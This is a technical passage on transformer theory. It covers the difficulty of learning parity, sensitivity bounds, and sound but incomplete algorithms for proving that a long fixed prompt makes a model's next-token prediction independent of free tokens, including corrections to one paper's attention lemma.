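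In the four-layer model, the signal that encodes the parity stays close to 1 or −1 at any input length. It avoids the $1/n$ limit because the position vectors grow without bound. They include the tenth power of the position, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. In the layer that reads off the parity, the top score then exceeds the next by an amount of order $n^6$, and softmax behaves almost like hard attention. The sines, cosines and rotations of standard positional encoding stay bounded, so they don't avoid the limit this way.

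### From representing parity to learning it

None of these constructions shows that training would find such a model. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers of the same depth as their hand-built model and tried many other settings, but none learned parity. When they slightly changed the weight that computes $k/n$ in the hand-built model, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have had difficulty recovering the solution.

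*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this difficulty through average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all strings of length $n$. The table compares parity with majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) and first (whether the first bit is a one).

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings whose answer no single flip changes | Learned in practice? |
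|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | $n$ | none | only on short strings |
| Majority | about $\sqrt{n}$ | nearly all | yes |
| First | 1 | none | yes, but often fails on longer strings |

They prove that a transformer with a highly sensitive output needs either large weights or a large stretching factor in layer normalisation. For parity, this requirement grows with the input's length. Their main theorem applies to models that compute parity with outputs of 1 and −1 and whose vectors are wide compared with their depth. If all the weights of such a model move by a tiny random amount, the average squared change in its output approaches at least about 1 on long inputs, which is the change from 1 to 0, halfway between the two answers. These models are therefore isolated points among all possible weights, and a tiny error in training would ruin them on long strings.

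In experiments on strings of length 4 to 30, models that had learned parity became steadily more fragile as the strings grew. For the other functions, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased with length. The theorem applies only to encoders in the limit of long inputs, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the training process.

Average sensitivity doesn't explain why transformers struggle with FIRST. Chiang and Cholak found that models trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance at length 1,000, because the first token received a smaller share of the attention in longer strings. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ solved the problem.

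Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, cover both cases by counting the strings whose answer stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. With $\varepsilon = 0$, they prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many such strings once the input is long enough. Parity and first have none, so the weights that compute either function at every length form a set of measure zero. The result doesn't rule out models that are correct up to some finite length. With $\varepsilon > 0$, only constant functions can keep a fixed margin at all lengths. Even majority can't, because one flip can change the answer when the ones and zeros are almost balanced.

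Recent work shows that parity is impossible for a single layer to compute, as well as hard to learn. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$, which is too slow for parity. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that a layer with $k$ heads and no feed-forward network can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, whatever the width of its vectors or the precision of its arithmetic.

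The case of one head and two bits shows why. The sign of the head's output depends only on the top of the softmax fraction, which is a constant plus one term for each bit. If $F(x_1x_2)$ stands for this sum, then

$$F(00) + F(11) = F(01) + F(10),$$

because both sides contain the same terms. Parity would require the left side to be at least zero and the right side to be negative. With $k$ heads, multiplying out the fractions gives products that each involve at most $k$ bits, and a similar cancellation rules out parity on $k+1$.

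Fixed tokens around the free bits only add constants to these fractions, so the limit also holds inside a longer prompt. An attention-only layer with eight heads cannot compute the parity of nine free bits, whatever fixed text surrounds them. This does not mean the model is overwhelmed, since its answer may still change with the bits.

All these limits apply to answers the model gives in one step. If the model writes down the parity of the bits read so far, each new value depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of every step stays bounded. Hahn and Rofin trained a model to do this and found little fragility even at lengths of around 300.

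## A computed proof for one trained model

Hahn's theorem covers every hard-attention transformer, but its constants are far too large for inputs of ordinary length. Stambler and colleagues compute limits for a single trained softmax model from its weights. Their Algorithm 1 takes the model, a fixed string, a query token and the total number of tokens, and returns either "Overwhelmed" or "Inconclusive".

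The model has one layer. Its attention heads and feed-forward network both take the normalised vectors as input, and the layer adds their outputs to the normalised vector of the query token. An output matrix then turns the sum into logits. The algorithm bounds how much each part can vary when the free string changes, combines the bounds into one number $W$, and compares $W$ with half the margin.

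### Worst-case deviation

The worst-case deviation of a function $f$ on a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ is the largest distance between its outputs on any two of them:

$$W(f;\mathcal{X}) = \max_{x,\,x' \in \mathcal{X}} \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_\infty .$$

The distance here is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so the vectors (2, 5) and (3, 1) are 4 apart. A Lipschitz constant would divide this distance by the distance between the inputs.

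Three rules let the algorithm build a limit for the whole model out of limits for its parts.

- **Triangle rule:** $W(f+g) \le W(f) + W(g)$. The worst pair of inputs for $f$ may not be the worst pair for $g$, so the true deviation can be much smaller. If $g = -f$, the sum never moves at all.
- **Lifting rule:** if $\mathcal{X}$ lies inside a larger set $\mathcal{Y} \times \mathcal{Z}$, then $W(f;\mathcal{X}) \le W(f;\mathcal{Y} \times \mathcal{Z})$. Two quantities that really vary together can therefore vary independently in the calculation, at the price of a looser limit.
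- **Composition rule:** $W(g \circ f) \le \mathrm{Lip}(g) \cdot W(f)$, where $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$.

A matrix's Lipschitz constant under this distance is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding into any one output. If 512 coordinates feed into a logit, with weights averaging 0.05 in absolute value, the constant is about 26. The logit changes by that many times the distance only if all 512 coordinates move by the full amount and all push the logit in the same direction.

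### From normalisation to attention shares

Stambler and colleagues normalise each coordinate of the embeddings across all positions of the input. A token whose embedding has the value $e$ in some coordinate gets the normalised value $Be + S$, with

$$B = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + \varepsilon}}, \qquad S = \beta - B\mu .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mathrm{Var}$ are the mean and variance of that coordinate over the input, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is the small stabilising constant. The paper calls $B$ the blowup and $S$ the shift. Both depend on the free string, so the algorithm first finds their ranges. The fixed tokens and the query token contribute known amounts to the mean, and each free token contributes an amount between the coordinate's smallest and largest values across the vocabulary's embeddings. If a coordinate runs from −1 to 1, 30 free tokens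 among 3,031 can move its mean by at most 60/3,031, or about 0.02. The algorithm finds the range of the variance in a similar way.

The lifting rule lets the algorithm drop the link between each free string and the $B$ and $S$ it produces, so $B$ and $S$ can now take any values in their ranges.

The algorithm next bounds the attention scores. Each score is a sum of products, and each product multiplies a coordinate of the query token's vector, a coordinate of the other token's vector and a weight. Adding up the largest possible value of every product gives an upper limit for the score, and adding up the smallest values gives a lower limit. The algorithm does this for the one token at a fixed position, while at a free position it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the extremes. Rotary encoding changes the weights from one position to the next, so each position needs its own calculation.

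As before, the limits on the scores give limits on the free string's attention share $\varphi$:

$$\varphi_{max} = \frac{\sum_{free} e^{s_j^{max}}}{\sum_{free} e^{s_j^{max}} + \sum_{fix} e^{s_i^{min}}}, \qquad
\varphi_{min} = \frac{\sum_{free} e^{s_j^{min}}}{\sum_{free} e^{s_j^{min}} + \sum_{fix} e^{s_i^{max}}} .$$

The fixed group includes the query token, and its share lies between $1-\varphi_{max}$ and $1-\varphi_{min}$.

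### How far one head can move

The head's output at the query token is

$$(1-\varphi)\,c + \varphi\,u,$$

where $c$ is the weighted average of the fixed tokens' value vectors and $u$ is the same for the free tokens. With normalisation across positions, four things can change this sum:

- The total share of the fixed group can change, by at most $\varphi_{max} - \varphi_{min}$. This moves the output by at most that amount times $V_{fix}$, the largest coordinate (ignoring its sign) of any fixed token's value vector.
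- The free tokens contribute at most $\varphi_{max} V_{free}$ to each of the two outputs being compared, where $V_{free}$ is the largest coordinate over the whole vocabulary.
- The fixed tokens' value vectors themselves can move, because $B$ and $S$ do. Let $\Delta$ be the most that any coordinate of them can change.
- Attention can shift from one fixed token to another, because the fixed tokens' scores also depend on $B$ and $S$. If no fixed score can move by more than $\eta$, the absolute changes in the tokens' proportions of the group's weight add up to at most $\eta$.

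Together these give

$$W_{head} \;\le\; (\varphi_{max}-\varphi_{min})V_{fix} + 2\varphi_{max}V_{free} + (1-\varphi_{min})\,(\eta V_{fix} + \Delta).$$

This is a corrected form of the paper's attention lemma, which lacks the $\eta$ term and differs in other ways described below.

The model concatenates the outputs of its heads, so the largest movement in any coordinate is the maximum over the heads, not the sum. Most transformers then multiply the concatenated outputs by another learned matrix, in which case that matrix's Lipschitz constant becomes an extra factor.

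### From the head to the verdict

The feed-forward network and the residual connection see only the query token's own normalised vector. That vector would be constant if $B$ and $S$ were. Let $W_{enc}$ be the most it can move, which is at most the width of $B$'s range times the size of the embedding, plus the width of $S$'s range. The paper takes the maximum over the whole vocabulary here, although the query token is known, so using that one token's embedding would give a tighter limit. The triangle and composition rules then yield

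$$W = \mathrm{Lip}(\text{output matrix}) \cdot \big(W_{attn} + \mathrm{Lip}(\text{feed-forward}) \cdot W_{enc} + W_{enc}\big),$$

where $W_{attn}$ is the largest $W_{head}$ over the heads. Finally, the algorithm runs the model on any one allowed input and measures the margin. If $W$ is below half of it, the answer is "Overwhelmed".

### A small example from start to finish

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, whose embeddings are the numbers 1, −1 and 0. The query token is a. The fixed string and the query token together contain as many a's as b's, and there are ten free tokens. There is no positional encoding, and $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

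The model has one attention head. Its score for a token is the query's normalised number times the token's normalised number, which is also the token's value. The feed-forward network doubles positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. If the layer's final number is $x$, the logits are $2x$ for a, $-2x$ for b and 0 for c, so the output matrix's Lipschitz constant is also 2.

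With 10,000 tokens, the mean rises to 0.001 if all ten free tokens are a and falls to −0.001 if they are all b. The variance stays between 0.999 (when all the free tokens are c) and 1. The table shows how these ranges lead to the verdict, and gives the same calculation for an input of 100 tokens.

| Quantity | 10,000 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup $B$ | 1 to 1.0005 | 1 to 1.054 |
| Shift $S$ | −0.001 to 0.001 | −0.105 to 0.105 |
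| Score of an a | 0.998 to 1.003 | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| Score of a b | −1.003 to −0.998 | −1.34 to −0.80 |
| Free share $\varphi$ | 0.02% to 0.18% | 1.3% to 25.5% |
| Limit for the head, $W_{head}$ | 0.0126 | 1.76 |
| Limit for the query's vector, $W_{enc}$ | 0.0025 | 0.265 |
| Feed-forward and residual, $3W_{enc}$ | 0.0075 | 0.79 |
| Total $W$, after doubling | 0.040 | 5.1 |
| Half the margin | 3.76 | 3.76 |
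| Answer | Overwhelmed | Inconclusive |

The margin comes from a free string of five a's and five b's. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the head outputs 0.76, the feed-forward network 2 and the residual connection 1. These sum to $x = 3.76$, which gives logits of 7.52, −7.52 and 0.

Trying the extreme free strings in the long input shows that no logit moves by more than about 0.016, so the computed limit of 0.040 is about 2.5 times as high as it needs to be. The proof succeeds by a wide enough margin that this doesn't matter.

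The model is also overwhelmed in the short input, even though the limit there exceeds half the margin. The query's normalised number never falls below 0.89, so the feed-forward network and the residual connection together contribute at least 2.6. The head can subtract at most 1.16, so the final number is always positive and the model always predicts a. The algorithm fails to prove this because it only bounds how far the logits can move, without distinguishing movements that favour the winning token from those that don't.

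### What the two answers mean

A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method returns yes, and complete if the method returns yes whenever the property holds. Algorithm 1 is designed to be sound, but the 100-token example shows that it is not complete.

An "overwhelmed" result is a proof for one model, one fixed string, one query token and one length. Someone who trusts the calculation needs no further tests on that case, provided the program rounds its limits outwards so that arithmetic errors can't make them too small. An "inconclusive" result gives no information about the model. Some free string may change the prediction, the limits may be too loose, or the sampled input may have had an unusually small margin. In the last case, a second sample could still complete the proof.

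Giving up completeness is common in this field. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that earlier incomplete methods for ordinary networks, which build limits layer by layer, scale better to large models than complete ones. Attention makes the limits harder to keep tight because it multiplies varying quantities together and then applies softmax. Both problems appear in the score step above, which treats the query's vector and the other token's vector as independent although both depend on the same $B$ and $S$.

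### An error in the attention lemma

The attention lemma in Stambler and colleagues' paper doesn't match the last line of its proof, and both are incorrect. The mismatch appears in the February 2025 version and the May 2025 revision. The table compares the lemma and the proof's last line with the corrected limit. $X_{fix}$ is the largest coordinate of a fixed token's vector before the value matrix multiplies it.

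| What moves | Lemma as stated | End of its proof | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total share of the fixed tokens | $2(\varphi_{max}-\varphi_{min})X_{fix}$ | $(\varphi_{max}-\varphi_{min})X_{fix}$ | $(\varphi_{max}-\varphi_{min})V_{fix}$ |
| Contribution of the free tokens | $2\varphi_{max}V_{free}$ | $2\varphi_{max}V_{free}$ | $2\varphi_{max}V_{free}$ |
| Value vectors of the fixed tokens | $\varphi_{max}\Delta$ | $(1-\varphi_{min})\Delta$ | $(1-\varphi_{min})\Delta$ |
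| Attention among the fixed tokens | none | none | $(1-\varphi_{min})\,\eta V_{fix}$ |

The first row omits the value matrix, apparently by mistake, since an earlier line of the proof includes it. The omission is harmless if the matrix shrinks the vectors. The lemma's factor of 2 also allows for a matrix that makes them up to twice as long.

In the third row, the share is correct at the end of the proof but not in the lemma as stated. The vectors that move belong to the fixed tokens, which hold nearly all the attention. When the free share is 1%, the lemma makes this term about 100 times too small.

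The last row describes a gap in the argument itself. The proof adds up the changes in the fixed tokens' weights without taking absolute values, so a gain for one token cancels a loss for another. If two tokens' weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, their total stays the same, but the head's output may change a great deal. The step is valid only when the fixed tokens' scores stay constant, because then all their weights grow or shrink by the same factor.

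A variant of the small example shows that the gap can produce a false proof. In this variant, the query token is c, the fixed string contains 4,995 a's and 4,995 b's, all the scores are multiplied by 1,000, and there is no feed-forward network. The query's embedding is 0, so its normalised number equals the shift, which is about −0.001 after ten free a's and 0.001 after ten free b's. With the free a's, the fixed a's score about −1 and the fixed b's about 1. With the free b's, these scores are reversed. The head's output changes from −0.76 to 0.76, and the predicted token changes from b to a.

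The free string always receives less than 1% of the attention, and its influence comes from changing how the other 99% is distributed. The lemma as stated limits the change in the head's output to 0.03, about a fiftieth of the true figure. The algorithm then computes a $W$ below 0.07 and half a margin of 0.76, and wrongly returns "Overwhelmed". With the corrected limit, $\eta$ is about 2 and the algorithm returns "Inconclusive".

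So Algorithm 1 as printed is not sound, and the theorem that depends on it needs the corrected lemma. The example uses artificial weights, so it is not evidence that errors of this size are common in trained models. The method still works with the corrected lemma, because the new terms shrink as the free string becomes a smaller part of the input, as the terms for the feed-forward network and the residual connection already do. The paper's experiments use a separate algorithm for reordered text, in which $B$ and $S$ are constant, so of these three faults only the missing value matrix can affect them.

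Anyone implementing the algorithm would also have to correct some smaller errors. The printed range for the shift omits the minus sign and $\beta$, so it has the right width but is in the wrong place. A listing described as finding the lowest score finds the highest. The score limits divide by the square root of the full embedding length, but the model's definition divides by the square root of the embedding length per head. With eight heads, the true scores are about 2.8 times as large as the calculated ones.

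### Standard normalisation makes the proof easier

Standard layer normalisation normalises each token's vector separately, so the free string can't affect the normalised vector of any other token in the first layer. $B$ and $S$ then each have a single known value per token instead of a range, and $W_{enc}$, $\eta$ and $\Delta$ are all zero. The feed-forward and residual terms disappear, leaving only the head's own movement.

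That movement also has a simpler limit. The average $c$ over the fixed tokens is now constant, so each coordinate of the output equals $c + \varphi(u - c)$. If a coordinate of the value vectors runs from $v_{min}$ to $v_{max}$ over the vocabulary, both $c$ and $u$ lie in that range, and therefore

$$W_{head} \le \varphi_{max}\,(v_{max} - v_{min}).$$

Suppose that in the 100-token example, normalisation left a, b and c at 1, −1 and 0 whatever the other tokens were. The free share is then at most 16.4%, which limits the head's movement to 0.33 and $W$ to 0.65. This is below half the margin, which is still 3.76, so the previously inconclusive case now has a proof.

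The limit of 0.33 is the best that score ranges alone can give in this example. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves the general problem of finding the largest softmax average when each score can lie anywhere in an interval. The average is largest when every score is at one end of its interval. Raising a token's score moves the average towards that token's value, so it increases the average only if the value is above it. Once the tokens are sorted by value, it is enough to try each cut-off, giving tokens above it their highest scores and tokens below it their lowest. The number of cut-offs grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The paper also proves that no sound method can give a tighter limit from the intervals alone. In tests on small attention models that classify images, a verifier with this step proved more cases than before and matched or beat slower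 methods.

A tighter limit requires information about which scores and values occur together. In the example, the head's output can move by at most 0.09. The limit is 0.33 because it allows a free token to have the score of "a" and the value of "b", but no token in the vocabulary has both.

For one head with standard normalisation, this information is enough for a complete test. Take the predicted token and a rival. Let $g$ be the part of the predicted token's lead that comes from the feed-forward network and the residual connection, and let $h_i$ be what token $i$'s value vector would add to the lead if it had all the attention. The lead is $g$ plus the weighted average of the $h_i$. Multiplying by the softmax denominator, which is positive, shows that the lead is positive exactly when

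$$\sum_i e^{s_i}(g + h_i) > 0 .$$

Each free position adds a separate term to the sum, so the worst free string has the token with the smallest $e^{s}(g+h)$ at every position. If the sum for that string is positive for every rival, the model is overwhelmed, and if it is negative for some rival, the string is a counterexample. The method fails with several heads because each head has its own denominator, so the sum no longer splits into one term per position.

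This simplicity depends on the feed-forward network running alongside attention. In the more common layout, the feed-forward network takes the head's output as its input, so its Lipschitz constant multiplies $W_{attn}$. A normalisation step between the two adds a further factor.

The paper's model also omits the causal mask. This doesn't affect the proof for one layer, because the last token can attend to every position even with a mask, and the keys and values come straight from the embeddings. With more layers it would matter, because without a mask the fixed tokens could attend to the free string and carry information about it into later layers.

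### Running time and the lengths one run covers

In their abstract, Stambler and colleagues give the time and memory needed as $\widetilde{O}(n_{fix}^2 + n_{free}^3)$. The formula describes how both grow with the numbers of fixed and free tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors and treating the model's size as constant. For 3,000 fixed and 30 free tokens, the squared term is 9 million and the cubed term is 27,000, so the fixed tokens account for nearly all of the sum.

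The paper doesn't derive this figure, and the steps of Algorithm 1 seem to need less computation. The work on the scores grows in proportion to each length, and computing the margin takes one run of the model. The cubed term probably comes from a linear program in the algorithm for reordered text.

The notation omits a large constant factor. With 30 free positions, a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of 512 numbers, the score step takes about 400 billion multiplications per head. A modern graphics processor can do that in seconds.

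Like the theorems, each run covers only one length, because the total number of tokens sets the number of free positions, the normalisation ranges and the distances that rotary encoding uses. Covering free strings of up to 30 tokens therefore takes 31 runs, one for each length from 0 to 30. The run for the empty string needs no limits because there is only one input.

Without positional encoding, and with standard normalisation, checking the longest case would be enough. The average $c$ would be the same at every length, and removing free tokens could only lower $\varphi_{max}$, so the outputs for shorter strings would fall within the range already computed. This argument fails with rotary encoding, because each added free token moves the query one place further from the fixed string and changes the scores of all the fixed tokens.

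## A tighter proof for reordered text, and its test

Algorithm 1 has to allow for any vocabulary token at every free position. Stambler and colleagues get tighter limits for a narrower case, where the free tokens are known and only their order can change. In this case, a model is overwhelmed if it predicts the same next token for every ordering.

The paper's example is a pair of Python functions that differ only in the order of two lines. One sets `a = 1` and then `b = a + 1`. The other reverses these lines, so it uses `a` before defining it. A model that ignores the order of these tokens predicts the same next token after the working function and the broken one.

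Running the model on both is enough to compare two orderings. A proof becomes useful when there are too many orderings to try, as with thirty different tokens, which can be arranged in about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ ways.

Ignoring order can also be desirable. Language models may change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. *Set-LLM* (2025) addresses this with a modified architecture whose output is provably the same for every order. Algorithm 2, Stambler and colleagues' method for reordered text, leaves the model unchanged and checks one input at a time.

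### What reordering leaves unchanged

Reordering the free tokens doesn't change the mean or variance of any coordinate, so the blowup $B$ and shift $S$ are constant. The outputs of the feed-forward network and the residual connection at the query token are therefore constant too, and only attention can change the logits.

The fixed tokens' scores are constant as well. When the free string's share $\varphi$ changes, all their weights therefore scale by the same factor and their average value vector $c$ stays the same, so the step that fails in Algorithm 1's lemma is valid here. The head's output is

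$$(1-\varphi)\,c + \sum_j a_j v_j ,$$

where the sum runs over the free tokens, each with its weight $a_j$ and value vector $v_j$. Reordering changes only the weights.

It does so only through rotary encoding. *Representational strengths and limitations of transformers* notes that attention by itself does not depend on the order of its inputs. Without positional encoding, this one-layer model would give the same output for every ordering, and there would be nothing to prove. In deeper models, *Set-LLM* cites a proof that the causal mask alone is enough to reconstruct the order of the input.

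With the value matrix restored, the limit for one head becomes

$$W_{head} \le (\varphi_{max}-\varphi_{min})V_{fix} + 2\varphi_{max}V_{free} .$$

$V_{free}$ is now the largest value coordinate among the actual free tokens rather than across the whole vocabulary. The remaining steps of Algorithm 2 are the same as in Algorithm 1, but without the feed-forward and residual terms.

### The largest and smallest share

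Let $w_{jt}$ be $e$ raised to the attention score that free token $t$ would get at position $j$. The fixed tokens and the query token contribute a constant total $F$ to the softmax denominator. If the free tokens contribute $A$, their share is $A/(F+A)$, which grows with $A$. The orderings with the largest and smallest $A$ therefore give the largest and smallest shares.

The simpler of the paper's two methods takes the largest $w_{jt}$ at each position separately, even if that uses the same token several times. The other method is a linear program, which optimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its variable $x_{jt}$ is the fraction of token $t$ placed at position $j$:

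$$\max \sum_{j,t} w_{jt}\,x_{jt} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t x_{jt} = 1 \text{ for every } j, \quad \sum_j x_{jt} = 1 \text{ for every } t, \quad x_{jt} \ge 0 .$$

Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the smallest $A$. The paper's printed version puts the sum over tokens inside the exponential. This must be a mistake, because the proof treats the program as a choice among orderings.

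If every $x_{jt}$ is 0 or 1, the solution is an ordering. The program also allows a token to be split between positions. Stambler and colleagues argue that the result is still a valid limit, because these extra options can only raise the maximum or lower the minimum.

The limit is exact. The program is a version of the assignment problem, which asks how to assign $n$ jobs to $n$ machines at the lowest total cost. MIT's *Lecture notes on bipartite matching* prove that every corner of the region of allowed solutions consists only of zeros and ones. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, so some ordering reaches the optimum.

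Splitting tokens between positions never helps. If a token is split between two positions, each of those positions must also contain part of another token, which is therefore split as well. Following these splits eventually leads back to an earlier entry, forming a loop. Adding a small amount to every second entry in the loop and subtracting it from the others leaves every row and column sum unchanged. Since the objective is linear, either this shift or its reverse leaves the total at least as high. Continuing that shift until an entry reaches zero removes a split, and repeating this removes them all.

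### Three tokens in three positions

Suppose the free tokens are a, b and c, the fixed total $F$ is 85, and $w_{jt}$ has these values:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Position 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Position 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The ordering "abc" has the smallest total, $4+4+2 = 10$, and "cab" has the largest, $1+7+7 = 15$. The other four have totals of 12 or 13. The free share therefore lies between 10/95 (10.5%) and 15/100 (15%).

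The simpler method adds up the largest entry in each row, $4+7+8 = 19$, even though all three belong to token a. Its lower total, $1+2+2 = 5$, uses c three times. This gives a range of 5.6% to 18.3% for the share, nearly three times as wide. Placing the largest entry first also misses the maximum. It puts a at position 3, and the best remaining arrangement has b at position 2 and c at position 1, for a total of 13.

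We can quickly check that no ordering exceeds 15 by giving the three rows the numbers 1, 4 and 5, and the columns 3, 2 and 0. Every entry in the table is at most the sum of its row's number and its column's number. An ordering uses each row and each column exactly once, so its total is at most $1+4+5+3+2+0 = 15$. For larger tables, such numbers let someone verify the optimum without solving the program again.

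The Hungarian method, which MIT describes, finds both the optimal assignment and these numbers in time that grows as $n^3$. This matches the cubed term in the paper's stated running time and keeps the calculation easy despite the number of orderings.

### Where the limit is still loose

An exact share doesn't give an exact limit on the output. If $V_{fix}$ and $V_{free}$ are both 1 in the example, the linear program lowers $W_{head}$ from 0.49 to 0.34. Of the 0.34, 0.30 comes from the term $2\varphi_{max}V_{free}$, which is calculated as if the two free strings had no tokens in common. The term would remain even without positional encoding, when reordering has no effect.

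Reordering changes only how much weight each token receives. For each of the 15 pairs of orderings in the example, the absolute changes in the three tokens' weights add up to at most 0.08. Replacing 0.30 with this figure would reduce the limit to about 0.13.

For a model with one head, the assignment problem can give a complete test. As before, the predicted token beats a rival exactly when the sum of $e^{s_i}(g+h_i)$ over all the tokens is positive. Reordering doesn't change $g$, the part of the lead from outside attention, or $h_i$, what token $i$ would add to the lead if it received all the attention. The worst ordering therefore solves an assignment problem with entries $w_{jt}(g+h_t)$. Solving one problem for each rival would determine whether any ordering changes the prediction.

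### Testing a trained model

Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer model with an embedding dimension of 512 on AG News, a collection of short news texts, for 20 epochs (complete passes through the training data). They used the tokeniser of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The fixed strings ranged up to about 500 tokens and were of three kinds:

- randomly chosen letters, digits, spaces and punctuation
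- sentences from the AG News test set
- the words "what is it", repeated

The free tokens came from either the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech or a sentence from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The query token was always a question mark.

The limit on the worst-case deviation tended to fall as the fixed string grew for every combination, but it fell steadily only for the repeated string. Below about 180 tokens, both the limit and the margin were nearly flat. The limit dropped sharply at about 180 tokens and again at about 350.

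With the repeated string and the Hamlet passage, the limit fell from roughly 1,000 to roughly 0.01 as the strings got longer, while the margin ranged from about 14 to 30. So the short strings were far from meeting the margin criterion, and the longest ones met it easily. With random strings, the margin was close to zero at some lengths, and almost no limit would have been low enough there. The linear program improved most on the simpler method when the fixed string was news text and the free tokens came from Hemingway.

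The paper's later tests of text generation start from overwhelming strings and cover all six combinations at around 480 tokens. This implies that Algorithm 2 found a proof for each combination at about that length.

The paper calls the drops a "phase transition" but doesn't explain them. Length alone can't account for a fall from 1,000 to 0.01, because going from 150 to 480 tokens cuts the free tokens' proportion of the input only about threefold. Most of the fall probably came from attention scores shifting in favour of the fixed tokens. The drops occurred at similar lengths for all three kinds of text, which suggests that rotary encoding contributed. The free tokens are always in the same positions just before the query token, while lengthening the fixed string puts some of its tokens farther away, at distances that may receive much higher scores.

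The proofs also depend on whether the program includes the value matrix that is missing from the printed lemma. For the longest repeated strings with the Hamlet passage, the proof would still hold even if the limit were several hundred times too small, but cases near the threshold don't have that margin.

The paper doesn't report a search for orderings that change the prediction, which could have helped to explain the inconclusive results.

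These experiments test only reorderings. The Hamlet passage has 26 words and punctuation marks, and a proof covers all of its more than $10^{24}$ distinct orderings. However, BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{116}$ strings of that length. Stambler and colleagues did not run Algorithm 1 on the trained model, so they have not demonstrated the guarantee for arbitrary free strings on any trained model.

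### Does it last as the model generates text?

Each proof covers only the next token. If that token is the same for every ordering, it can count as fixed text, and another run of the algorithm can check the token after it. If every run succeeds, the whole continuation is the same for all orderings under greedy decoding.

Stambler and colleagues followed about a dozen generated tokens in each of the six combinations. With the Hamlet passage and either the repeated or the random fixed string, the limit stayed roughly constant and the model remained provably overwhelmed throughout. With the Hamlet passage and news text, and with the Hemingway passage and any of the three kinds of fixed string, the limit peaked after a few tokens and the proof failed.

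If the proof fails at one step, different orderings may have produced different tokens there. The text from that step on is then no longer proven to be the same for every ordering, even if the limit later falls below half the margin again. The failure doesn't show that the continuations actually differed. In ordinary generation, each new token also supplies the query for the next step, which changes all the attention scores, so a limit far below half the margin at one step doesn't guarantee a proof at the next.

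## Why enough fixed text overwhelms a whole class of transformers

Algorithms 1 and 2 each test one trained model on one fixed string. A more general argument, which requires no calculation on a model's weights, shows that enough fixed text overwhelms almost any softmax transformer of a standard design. However, it doesn't establish how much text is enough.

### One token repeated many times

Stambler and colleagues prove a simple case for their one-layer model without positional encoding. The fixed string repeats one token, which is also the query token. The free string can be anything, and it can grow as long as its share of the input shrinks to zero, as with 1,000 free tokens in a million and 10,000 in 100 million. The theorem also assumes a positive margin when the whole input consists of the repeated token. Under these conditions, the model predicts the same next token for every free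 string once the input is long enough.

The proof uses the margin criterion. When every token is the same, all the value vectors are equal, so their weighted average and the margin are the same at any length. As the fixed string grows, the free string has less and less effect on the mean and variance, so the blowup and shift stabilize. The free tokens' score advantage stays below some constant, so their share of attention vanishes. The worst-case deviation therefore shrinks to zero and eventually falls below half the margin.

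The gap in the paper's attention lemma does not matter here, because all the fixed tokens have the same value vector. Moving attention from one to another therefore does not change the attention output.

The paper's unusual normalisation subtracts each coordinate's average over the input, which leaves zero when the input repeats one token. Only the learned constant $\beta$ remains, so the model's prediction in the limit is the same whichever token is repeated. With standard layer normalisation, the prediction would depend on the token.

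### Continuity at any depth

Pasten and colleagues prove a far more general result. It covers decoders (transformers with causal masking) with any fixed number of layers, as long as the vectors that encode position stay within a fixed bound. Sinusoidal and rotary encoding both qualify. The functions that compute the attention weights, the values and the rest of each layer only have to be continuous. Feed-forward networks and standard layer normalisation with a positive stabilising constant meet this condition.

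By their continuity theorem, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a fraction $\delta > 0$ such that replacing at most a fraction $\delta$ of an input's tokens, other than the last, changes no next-token probability by more than $\varepsilon$. The fraction depends on the model and on $\varepsilon$, but not on the input's length. If $\delta$ is 0.1%, the bound holds for replacing any one token other than the last in an input of 1,000 tokens, or any 1,000 such tokens in an input of a million.

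For encoders, this already follows from Hahn's work. His limit of $K/n$ per changed token adds up to $K\delta$ over $\delta n$ changed tokens, which is small if $\delta$ is small enough.

The main reason is the same for decoders. All the vectors stay in a bounded region however long the input is, so each token's attention weight before normalisation lies between two positive constants $c$ and $C$. The changed tokens together therefore receive at most a share $\delta C/c$ of the last token's attention. This is the earlier inequality for the free string's share, with $C/c$ in place of $e^D$.

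### Why causal masking makes the proof harder

Changing the first token of a long text barely affects the other vectors in an encoder, because every position spreads its attention over the whole text. In a decoder, the second position attends to only two tokens and the tenth to only ten, so their vectors may change a lot. After one layer, several early vectors differ between the original and changed texts, and the next layer could spread the difference further.

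The proof handles this by letting the first $\varepsilon n/2$ positions differ noticeably, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest fraction of positions allowed to do so after one layer. Every later position attends to at least $\varepsilon n/2$ tokens, of which at most $\delta n$ are changed, so the changed tokens make up at most a fraction $2\delta/\varepsilon$ of them. If $\delta$ is small enough, the argument about attention shares works at all of these later positions except the changed ones.

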